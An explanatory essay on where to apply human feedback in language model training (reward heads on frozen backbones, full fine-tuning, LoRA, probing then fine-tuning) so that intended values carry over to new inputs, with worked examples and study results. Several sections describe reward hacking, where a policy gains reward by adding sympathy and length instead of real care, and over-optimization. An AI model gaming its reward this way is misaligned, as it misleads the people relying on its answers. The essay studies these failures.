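# Where in a Model to Apply Human Feedback so that Intended Values Generalize

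## What feedback can change inside a model

In language model training, human feedback is a record of people's judgments about a model's responses. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, which produces a preference pair. Developers collect these judgments because recognizing a helpful or considerate answer is much easier than writing a rule that defines one.

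Human feedback takes effect only when a training procedure uses it to set parameters in a model, and developers can choose which parameters to set. They can train a small scoring layer on top of an otherwise fixed network, train a whole second network to score responses, add corrections to the internal signals of the model that answers, or change that model's weights. This choice is the *placement* of the feedback. People judge some thousands of responses, and the model then receives inputs that nobody judged. Placement may affect whether the model behaves as the judges intended on those inputs.

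### From a prompt to a score

A user might ask, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and get a response that warns of a possible interaction and recommends asking a pharmacist. A language model splits the prompt and response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the last token's vector comes to carry information about the whole text.

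The vector at a given layer and token is called a *hidden state*, or activation. Much of the arithmetic that produces it has the form h′ = Wh + b, in the notation of *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The model multiplies the incoming vector h by a matrix of weights W, then adds a fixed vector b. Properties of the text, such as its politeness, often correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. A property that we can read from the hidden states in this way is called a *feature*.

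The output head is the last part of the model and turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The rest of the network is the *backbone*. To write a response, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

A reward model is the same kind of network with a different ending. Developers remove the output head and put in a *reward head*, a single vector of weights w, which gives the whole response one score:

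r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and h(x, y) is the backbone's final hidden state at the last token. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this as the default design. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head has 4,096 weights, while a typical backbone has billions. The head can use only what the backbone computed, so if nothing in h(x, y) reflects whether the response mentions the drug interaction, no choice of w can reward mentioning it.

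### Learning from one comparison

People supply comparisons, and the reward head produces scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects them. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For a pair with a chosen and a rejected response, the training loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is a response's score. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

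Suppose the hidden state had only two entries. *Care* measures how well the response covers the risks, and *manner* measures how polite and long it is. (Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and few have such clear meanings.) The careful ibuprofen answer has the hidden state (0.9, 0.8), and a curt "Yes, that's fine" has (0.2, 0.1). With head weights w = (1, 1), the scores are 1.7 and 0.3. The difference is 1.4, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the careful answer is 0.80, and the loss is 0.22. If the person had marked the curt answer as better, the loss would have been 1.62.

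Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For this pair, the update to w points along the difference between the two hidden states, (0.7, 0.7), so the weights on care and manner increase equally. If the backbone is trainable, training also adjusts the weights that produce the hidden states.

Human comparisons of responses are noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking produced a set of pairwise comparisons. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings were in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%.

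### The usual pipeline

The InstructGPT recipe has three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on responses written by people (supervised fine-tuning, with about 13,000 prompts). They train a reward model on comparisons (33,000 prompts). Then they use reinforcement learning (31,000 prompts): the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The model that produces the responses is the *policy*. Its training maximizes

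average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. A larger β keeps it closer.

Training recipes have grown since then. Lambert's *Training Overview* describes pipelines up to 2026 with many rounds of training, rewards from checking answers to math problems, and specialist models whose skills developers distill into a single model. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, still uses learned preference rewards in its last stage.

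### Two choices of placement

This pipeline determines where the learned standard is stored and what changes in the model that acts. People often conflate the two. The standard can be stored in a head on a frozen backbone, in a whole reward model, or in the policy itself. Direct preference optimization stores it in the policy by training on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

A reward model trained on human feedback can be used with or without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays the same. It writes, say, 16 responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The same reward model could instead be used for reinforcement learning, which can change all of the policy's weights. If reinforcement learning gives a bad result, the cause might be the standard stored in the reward model or the way optimization changed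 the policy. An experiment has to hold one of these fixed to find out which.

Changes inside the acting model fall into two groups, changes to weights and changes to activations, and Xu and colleagues fit both into one formula:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the change. Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer learns ΔW and Δb. LoRA trains fewer parameters by building ΔW as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and leaves the original weights fixed. Activation steering adds only a vector. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the three methods compare as follows.

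| Change | What it adds to the hidden state (at strength 1) | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the layer | ΔW h + Δb | about 16.8 million |
| LoRA with rank 16 | BA h | 131,072 |
| Steering vector | Δb | 4,096 |

The middle column matters more than the counts. A steering vector pushes every hidden state h in the same direction by the same amount. The effect of a weight change depends on h, so it can be strong on medical questions and negligible on requests for poems. Weight training can therefore learn a wider range of rules, including wrong ones.

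### Many rules fit the same feedback

A whole dataset could resemble the ibuprofen pair, with thousands of preference pairs on medical advice in which the careful answer is always also the politer and longer one. This example is simplified but plausible. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had 1,454 people rate answers to patients' questions from an online forum, some written by physicians and some by ChatGPT. Raters scored ChatGPT's answers higher for quality, but those answers also contained more reassurance and validation and had more structure. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies and similarly found that chatbot answers were both more empathetic and longer. Someone who collected preferences between such answers would have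 trouble telling which property the raters preferred.

The test comes from another field. A tenant asks whether a landlord can evict them over a dog. The careful answer is three blunt sentences about what the lease says, with hidden state (0.9, 0.1). The careless one is long, warm and wrong, with hidden state (0.2, 0.8). Three different heads, all equally good on the medical pair, give these probabilities that a person prefers the careful answer:

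| Head weights (care, manner) | Medical pair | Legal pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (1, 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

More medical pairs of the same kind would not separate them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this general problem underspecification. It occurs when a training pipeline can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such predictors can behave very differently once deployed.

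Which rule the model learns must then depend on something other than the feedback, such as where the feedback is applied. Training only the head, starting from zero, moves the weights along (0.7, 0.7) at every step, so they end up equal and the model is at chance on the legal pair. If the frozen backbone represented manner on twice the scale, the head would end up with twice as much weight on manner as on care, and it would get the legal pair wrong. If the backbone is trainable, training can also stretch or shrink the features themselves, and it can damage useful ones, a problem known as feature distortion.

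The backbone clearly influences real reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. Within each set of 25, accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution typically varied by about a percentage point or less. Yet on two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

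*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained from Llama and Gemma, two families of openly available models, with identical preference data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version ranked words of individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words of love and friendship lower. Closing most of that gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and a gap remained even then with reward models built on a third family, Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but the models learned different standards from the same data.

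Which changes training is allowed to make to the acting model also matters. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a small chat model on bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers on unrelated topics. They extracted the dominant direction of each LoRA weight update, then retrained the original model on the same examples while removing that direction from every gradient. Misaligned answers on unrelated topics fell about fivefold, and the model still learned the medical task. This directly shows that restricting the update can change what carries over, but it bears on human feedback only by analogy, because the training was supervised and used no preference pairs.

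### Distribution shift and reward hacking

The move from medical to legal questions is a *distribution shift*, because the inputs the model receives in use come from a different source than its training data. Test data from the same source as the training data is *in-distribution*, and data from a different source is *out-of-distribution*. Cues that occur together in one source may not occur together in the other. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), British participants who did not know who had written the legal advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's answers than on lawyers', although ChatGPT's were shorter (124 words on average against 170). The experimenters did not check whether the advice was correct, so the study doesn't show which answers were more careful, but it does show that people don't always prefer longer ones.

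Reward models nonetheless rely on such cues. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, and *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on hard pairs that control for style. This reliance can be far stronger than the preference in the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined training pairs in which only one response used jargon and found that people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. It then tested reward models trained on that data on new pairs in which one response was a jargon-heavy rewrite of the other, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

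Optimization makes this worse. Suppose developers run reinforcement learning against the head with weights (1, 1). The policy can raise its score by adding a warning that matters to this particular patient, or by adding two more paragraphs of sympathy. Expressing sympathy takes no knowledge of pharmacology and raises the score on almost any question, so training may well converge on it. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. If it goes far enough, quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimization.

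Reward hacking and distribution shift are closely linked because reinforcement learning itself causes a shift. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses less and less like the ones people compared, so good test accuracy beforehand offers limited protection. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports learned rewards on three benchmark tasks that had high test accuracy but led to poor policies when optimized, even with large amounts of preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, where summarizers tuned for factual accuracy became too brief and those tuned for general quality became too wordy. The KL penalty can limit the damage by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

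## Why fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

Developers can adapt a pretrained model by training only a linear head on its fixed backbone (*linear probing*) or by updating every weight (*full fine-tuning*). For years, full fine-tuning seemed the obvious choice. It usually gave better accuracy on held-out data from the training source, and researchers mostly used linear probes to study what a network represents.

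Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that the ranking can reverse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and proved why this happens in a very small model. They tested only image classification, not human preferences or values. But the mechanism follows from how gradients work, and reward models and policies also learn from gradients.

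### The two-layer model

The proof uses about the simplest network that has both a backbone and a head:

f(x) = v · Bx

The input x is a list of d numbers. The backbone is a matrix B that turns x into k features, and the head v has k weights. Probing trains v and keeps B at its pretrained value B₀. Fine-tuning trains both B and v.

With the squared error (f(x) − y)² as the loss on a training example, the gradients are

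- for the head v: 2(f(x) − y) Bx
- for the backbone B: 2(f(x) − y) v xᵀ

The gradient for the backbone B contains the training input x as a factor, so a training step changes B by some multiple of v xᵀ. If a direction u in input space is orthogonal to x, the step changes its features, Bu, by the same multiple of v(x · u), which is zero. Training on many examples adds up these steps, so features still don't change in any direction orthogonal to all of the examples.

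Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves those of other inputs as they were after pretraining. This is called *feature distortion*. Training changes only some directions in feature space, and the head adapts to those changes. The head then receives out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, whose features have not changed. Doubling every feature for every input would not cause this mismatch, because halving the head's weights would compensate.

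### A worked example

Suppose there are two input dimensions and one feature, with pretrained weights B₀ = (0.6, 0.8). The true function is (1.2, 1.6) · x, which is twice the pretrained feature, so the feature itself needs no change. The training data contains a single input, (1, 0), with target 1.2.

With linear probing, v × 0.6 must equal 1.2, so v = 2. The model's overall weights are then 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which give the correct output for every input, including (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

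Fine-tuning from v = 0 takes a different path. Write B as (b₁, b₂). The second entry of the training input is zero, so b₂ stays at 0.8. With very small steps, the other two numbers change at the rates

dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1.2) b₁  and  db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1.2) v.

The rate for v times v equals the rate for b₁ times b₁, so v² and b₁² grow equally fast, and v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −0.36. Training ends when vb₁ = 1.2. These two conditions give v ≈ 1.02 and b₁ ≈ 1.18. On the input (0, 1), the model predicts 1.02 × 0.8 ≈ 0.81, about half the true value.

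| Method | v | B | Prediction on (1, 0), true value 1.2 | Prediction on (0, 1), true value 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1.02 | (1.18, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.81 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, so this is another case of underspecification.

Early stopping, the usual remedy for overfitting, would make the prediction on (0, 1) worse here. A correct prediction on that input needs v = 2, and the head weight v rises steadily from 0 to 1.02 during training, so the prediction is best when training ends. If v did reach 2, the conservation rule would put b₁ at about 2.09 and the model would predict 4.18 on the training input, so fine-tuning doesn't get both inputs right at any point on its path.

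### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends this to any number of features and training examples. It assumes that one set of features B\*, with one head v\*, gives the right answer both in-distribution and OOD, and that the pretrained B₀ lies within a small distance ε of B\*. The shift has to be large. The training inputs span only m of the d input dimensions, with m < d − k, while the test inputs extend in every direction. The head starts at zero or at random values. The pretrained features must also respond at least partly to directions outside the training data, since otherwise there would be nothing out there to get wrong. Then, at every moment of fine-tuning,

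√(OOD error) ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ measures the spread of the test inputs in the direction where it is smallest, and cos θ measures the overlap between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The true function is w\*, and φ measures how wrong the initial head is, with φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|.

The worked example needs a third, irrelevant input dimension to satisfy m < d − k. If the test inputs spread equally in all directions (σ = 1), then cos θ = 0.8, φ = 4 and ‖w\*‖ = 2, and the bound is 0.8 × 4/9 ≈ 0.36. The actual root error is 0.79, so the bound is loose, but it still shows that the error can't reach zero.

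The proof uses a general version of the conservation rule, which links the size of the head to the size of the features. Features outside the training directions never change, so the model can be right about them only if the head gets close to v\*. If the head starts far from v\*, it either stays too far away, which leaves the model wrong about those features, or moves a long way, which by the conservation rule also changes the features in the training directions a lot and makes the model wrong about them.

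As the pretrained features approach perfection, probing's OOD error becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's. Fine-tuning has lower error in-distribution, because if the pretrained features are slightly off, no head can fit the training data exactly, whereas fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

Newer theory favors early stopping but doesn't contradict the worked example. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) studied why a few passes over the data are often enough when fine-tuning language models. They proved that, for sufficiently wide networks stopped at the right time, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of fine-tuning examples. But they measured error on the same distribution those examples came from. Early stopping also works by keeping a model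 from fitting noise, which the worked example doesn't have.

### Probing first, then fine-tuning

The bound depends on φ, the error of the initial head, so one possible remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from that head. Practitioners had occasionally used this procedure, *LP-FT*, as a rule of thumb, but not to improve OOD accuracy. In the worked example, LP-FT starts its second stage at v = 2 with zero loss. Both gradients are zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the model stays correct everywhere.

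Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT avoids distortion when the pretrained features are perfect. They acknowledged that this guarantee is weak, because probing alone would already be correct in that case. For imperfect features, the support for LP-FT is experimental.

### Ten image datasets

Kumar and colleagues used networks pretrained on large image collections, mostly without category labels. They trained the networks on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. They chose learning rates and stopping times using only in-distribution data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

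| Test data | Fine-tuning | Probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of six | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| OOD, average of ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet: from sketches to photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17: from some kinds of an animal to others | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| FMoW: from satellite images of North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
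| CIFAR-10.1: a near-copy of the training dataset | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. A good part of its average lead came from DomainNet, without which the lead would be about five points. LP-FT did at least as well as both other methods almost everywhere. On Entity-30, it scored slightly below probing (62.3% against 63.2%), a difference within the margin of error.

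Kumar and colleagues also tested whether overfitting was the problem. They used the OOD test data to choose each method's stopping time and learning rate, which should have fixed fine-tuning's accuracy if overfitting were the cause. Its accuracy rose to 61.3%, still well below probing's 67.1%. They then measured how far the features of Living-17 images moved during training. Fine-tuning moved in-distribution features by 0.0188 on average and OOD features by 0.0167, while LP-FT moved both by about 0.001.

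I think the first pair of numbers is only weak evidence for the theory. In the theory's cleanest case, OOD features don't move at all, but here they moved almost as much as the in-distribution features. Real images from a new source still share many directions with the training images. The much smaller movement under LP-FT supports the theory more strongly.

### Where fine-tuning does better

The theorem assumes good features and a large shift, and fine-tuning can outperform probing when either is missing. On CIFAR-10.1, which was designed to closely resemble CIFAR-10, fine-tuning beat probing by almost ten points. To test the effect of feature quality, Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a weaker pretrained network, and fine-tuning reached 71% OOD accuracy while probing reached 66%.

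Changing the worked example shows why weak features hurt probing. If the pretrained feature is (0.28, 0.96), which points well away from the true direction, probing must set v = 1.2/0.28 ≈ 4.29 to fit the training input. It then predicts 4.11 on (0, 1), where the true value is 1.6. Fine-tuning ends with v ≈ 1.08 and predicts 1.03 on the same input. Because probing keeps the pretrained feature fixed, it carries the feature's errors over to new inputs along with its strengths.

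High probe accuracy does not show that features are good in the required sense. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Klindt (2026) tested six pretrained vision networks on generated images and found more structure than random features would give, but much less than a linear representation would. A probe can predict a property accurately even when the hidden states curve in directions that the probe ignores, and that curvature matters for out-of-distribution generalization.

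In some specialized fields, frozen features fail even without a deliberate shift. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared several ways of adapting a pretrained model, and linear probing came last, with a validation AUC of 59.5%. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and guessing gives 50%.)

### LP-FT in a language model

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, applied the idea to text, using RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 classification datasets. Their analysis treats the network as approximately linear in its weights near the start of fine-tuning and covers only a single pass of training. Under this approximation, the change in an input's features is proportional to the prediction errors multiplied by the head's weights. The backbone's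 contribution to the change in output contains the head's weights twice, because the change in features passes through the head again.

The same movement of the features therefore changes the output more when the head is larger. Probing produces large heads because the classification loss keeps falling as predictions become more confident. After probing on Amazon reviews, the head's norm (its overall size) was about 120, compared with 0.95 after ordinary fine-tuning. Features moved by 2.3 under LP-FT and by 19.4 under fine-tuning. So LP-FT protects features partly because its head is large and partly because its head is nearly correct.

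The OOD accuracies are less favorable to the original story. Tomihari and Sato trained on the Amazon reviews to classify sentiment into three classes, then tested on three other sentiment datasets:

| Method | Amazon (in-distribution) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
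| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| Probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

Probing scored below fine-tuning on all three shifted datasets, by almost 16 points on SST-5. LP-FT scored above fine-tuning on two of them, but only by about one standard deviation between runs. Probing followed by LoRA changed the features as little as LP-FT did and still scored below plain fine-tuning on every shifted dataset. LoRA on its own changed them several times more and had the best accuracy on two of the shifted datasets. Small feature changes evidently don't guarantee good OOD accuracy. One likely reason is that RoBERTa's frozen features did not represent sentiment well enough for a linear head, which would put this experiment outside the theorem's assumptions.

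The large head also makes the model overconfident, so its predicted probabilities don't match its accuracy. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the largest gap between the two was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for fine-tuning. Dividing all the output scores by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, without changing which answer the model ranks first.

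### Shortcuts in the training data

Feature distortion is a separate problem from the one in the ibuprofen example, where the feedback did not distinguish care from manner. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) studies a visual version of the ibuprofen problem. Neural networks tend to rely on simple cues that predict the label, even when a more complex cue would generalize better. This is called simplicity bias.

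Trivedi and colleagues made "domino" images by joining a picture of an object to a handwritten digit. The object determined the correct label, but during training the digit matched that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images. At test time they took the objects from a different dataset and paired them with digits at random, so a model that relied on the digit would do badly. Accuracy on these images, in percent, was as follows.

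| Digit matches object in training | Probing | Fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

In the last row, the probe mostly used the object, even though the training labels contained no information about which half of the image mattered. This is probably because the backbone had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects, so its frozen features represented objects far more prominently than digits. Full fine-tuning, which also updates the backbone, strengthened the digit features.

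This is encouraging for frozen features, but only if pretraining favored the intended cue. If a language model's backbone represents manner more strongly than care, a probe will rely on manner, and so will LP-FT, which starts from that probe. Trivedi and colleagues point out that once a probe reaches a low loss by using a simple cue, little gradient may remain for learning the complex one.

They tried to improve the probe, for example by training it on hidden states perturbed to make its predictions less certain. On the dominoes, fine-tuning after these modified probes raised accuracy with random digits by at least two points over ordinary LP-FT. On real datasets, there was hardly any benefit for Living-17, but the best variant raised average OOD accuracy for CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 89.0%.

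Trivedi and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10, where the backbone had to change most to suit the task, full fine-tuning handled one set of image corruptions much better than LP-FT (75.5% against 67.9%) and was far better at detecting images that belonged to no known class. So keeping features close to their pretrained values can prevent a network from learning something it needs.

### When the task needs a new feature

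The original theorem assumes that the pretrained network already has every feature the task requires. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) drops that assumption. Its target function is a sum of m + 1 features, and the pretrained network has m of them. The network is nonlinear because each feature outputs zero when its input is negative.

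Linear probing can't add the missing feature, so it fits the data as well as it can by putting the wrong weights on the m features it has. When LP-FT moves on to fine-tuning, the network starts to learn the new feature, and the other head weights have to move to their correct values. Because the backbone is now trainable, the old features change along with those weights, so LP-FT delays the distortion but doesn't prevent it.

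Boursier and Flammarion confirmed this in a simulation with 20 pretrained features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. They measured distortion by fitting a new head to the original pretraining task after fine-tuning and checking how much error remained. LP-FT performed well at first, then deteriorated, and ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning.

Two other methods learned the new feature and kept the old ones nearly intact. One lets the head learn much faster than the backbone, so the head stays close to its best value for the current features. The other, L2-SP, penalizes the squared distance between the backbone's weights and their pretrained values. Both needed many more passes over the data. For an idealized version of the fast-head method, Boursier and Flammarion proved that the number of examples needed grows with the input dimension d but not with m,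 whereas learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples.

Kumar and colleagues had found that LP-FT did better than both a penalty and a faster-learning head on Living-17. The results are compatible, because Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet, on which the backbone had been pretrained, so the backbone probably already had the important features. It is much harder to know in advance whether a backbone already represents what human judges care about. The choice among these protective methods therefore matters for reward models, some of which now use them.

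### Which layers to change

Instead of training only the head or the whole network, developers can train one group of layers and freeze the rest. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best group depends on what has changed. They first trained a network on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned it on a small set of labeled examples from the new distribution. Unlike in Kumar and colleagues' setting, the network therefore got some feedback on the kind of data it would face.

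| What changes | Example | Best part to tune | Accuracy, best part | Accuracy, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw input | Blurred or noisy images | First block | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| The features | New subtypes of familiar categories (Entity-30) | A middle block | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| The link from features to labels | Hair color no longer goes with gender (CelebA) | Last layer | 86.2 | 82.2 |

A two-layer model shows why some changes in the data call for tuning the first layer and others the last. If the new inputs are the old ones multiplied by an invertible matrix A, tuning the first layer can undo A, and everything after it still works. Tuning only the last layer may fail, because the frozen first layer may have discarded information that the task now needs. If the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by a constant, the last layer can absorb the constant. Lee and colleagues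 also proved that, with few examples, tuning only the first layer can succeed where full fine-tuning fails. Full fine-tuning also changes the last layer to suit the new examples, so that layer no longer fits the features of inputs missing from the small dataset.

Finding the best block to fine-tune by trial requires a separate training run for each block. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues used a single run in which they set each layer's learning rate based on the size of its gradient relative to the size of its weights. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but usually did worse than fine-tuning only the best block.

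The choice of layer matters even when the backbone stays frozen. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) compared probes at different depths of pretrained vision networks. When the new data differed strongly from the pretraining data, the final layers gave worse features than intermediate layers. A reward head normally reads the final hidden state, so the backbone may have the right features even if the head performs poorly.

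The CelebA result suggests a simple experiment for human feedback, because the ibuprofen problem has the same structure. If developers can collect some comparisons like the one about the tenant's dog, retraining only the head on a balanced set may be enough to separate care from manner. Lee and colleagues tested this kind of correction on photographs of faces and birds, so its success with preferences would depend on whether a language model's frozen features distinguish care from manner.

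## Training a small head on frozen features

The simplest placement keeps the pretrained backbone frozen and uses feedback only to train a small head. Feature distortion can't occur because the features don't change. The drawback is that the head can use only what the backbone already computes, including its mistakes.

### The procedure

A developer who has collected preference pairs would go through these steps:

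1. Run the frozen model on every prompt and response and save the hidden states. The backbone never changes, so one pass per text is enough.
2. Pick a layer. Reward models normally use the last one, but a head can read any of them.
3. Pool the tokens' hidden states into a single vector h, either by keeping the last token's or by averaging over the response.
4. Optionally, rescale each entry of h to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data. Otherwise, features that the backbone happens to represent on a larger scale have more influence.
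5. Fit the head's weights w with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the feedback consists of yes/no labels, fit the head to predict the probability of a yes.
6. Repeat for several layers and keep the one that does best on separate development data. The score w · h can then rank responses or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Two studies came to opposite conclusions about whether to pool by taking the last token or by averaging. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got better results from the last token (0.834 against 0.761, where 1 is perfect). Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found averaging better by 7.5 percentage points. The prompts probably explain the difference. Xie and colleagues ended each text with a question about the response, so the model would prepare its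 answer in the last hidden state. Li and colleagues ended the text with the response itself, so the model had no question to answer at the last token.

### Why only the features and the comparisons matter

For each preference pair, let d be the hidden state of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A standard training objective is

L(w) = average of log(1 + e^(−w · d)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is a penalty of fixed strength λ on large weights.

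The loss on one pair depends only on z = w · d, and it is convex in z because its second derivative, σ(z)σ(−z), is always positive. Since z is linear in w, the average loss over all pairs is convex in w, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But there may be no single best w. For the ibuprofen pair, d = (0.7, 0.7), and the heads (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have the same loss. Doubling any of them lowers the loss further. The penalty adds curvature λ in every direction, so there is exactly one minimum. Gradient descent with small enough steps converges to it from any starting point.

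Training the backbone as well removes this guarantee, because the head's weights then multiply weights that are also changing. In the two-layer example, fine-tuning produced different models depending on whether the head started at 0 or at 2.

At the minimum, the gradient is zero, which gives

λw = average of σ(−w · d) d

The factor σ(−w · d) is the probability the head assigns to the wrong preference. So the head is a weighted sum of the difference vectors, with the largest weights on the pairs it still gets wrong.

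The legal question about the tenant's dog shows what this means in practice. Its difference vector is (0.7, −0.7), because the careful answer was the blunt one. With λ = 0.138, mixing copies of the medical and legal pairs gives these heads:

| Share of legal pairs | Head (care, manner) | Probability of preferring the careful answer, medical | Same, legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
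| 5% | (1.09, 0.86) | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 50% | (1.39, 0.00) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Only the legal pairs show whether people want care or manner, but at 5% of the data they barely change the head. In a balanced mix, the head's weight on manner drops to zero.

Real training differs from this ideal in two ways. First, developers sometimes leave out the penalty. Without it, if the head can rank every training pair correctly, its weights keep growing, and their direction moves toward the one that separates the pairs by the widest margin. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found this movement so slow that it was still incomplete after ten times the usual number of training steps. Second, developers tend to use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's steps, and Li and colleagues note that where it ends up depends on that rescaling.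 For their own heads, choosing among 540 combinations of optimizer settings changed benchmark accuracy by only 0.0003.

If the optimizer hardly matters, a head trained on frozen features can fail to learn the intended value mainly because it can't read that value from the hidden states or because the comparisons don't distinguish the value from other properties.

### What a few thousand weights can express

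A linear head gives each feature one fixed weight and sums the results. It can learn that care matters more than manner, but not that detail is good in a tutorial and bad in an emergency, unless the backbone already has a feature for "detail where detail helps". A head with a hidden layer could form that feature by combining detail with context.

Larger heads have helped little. Xie and colleagues raised their score from 0.834 to 0.840 by adding a hidden layer of 64 units. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used frozen hidden states to estimate how much reward a model's answers would earn. The linear head's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.834. None of seven larger heads exceeded 0.814, although two had slightly smaller average errors.

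A large head can fail to fit even its own training data. In *OR Else* (2026), a head with about a million parameters on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranked only 60–61% of its 8,000 training pairs correctly. Some of the errors may come from noise in the preferences, but the frozen model may also lack the relevant features because it is small and its weights are compressed to 4 bits.

### Last-layer retraining

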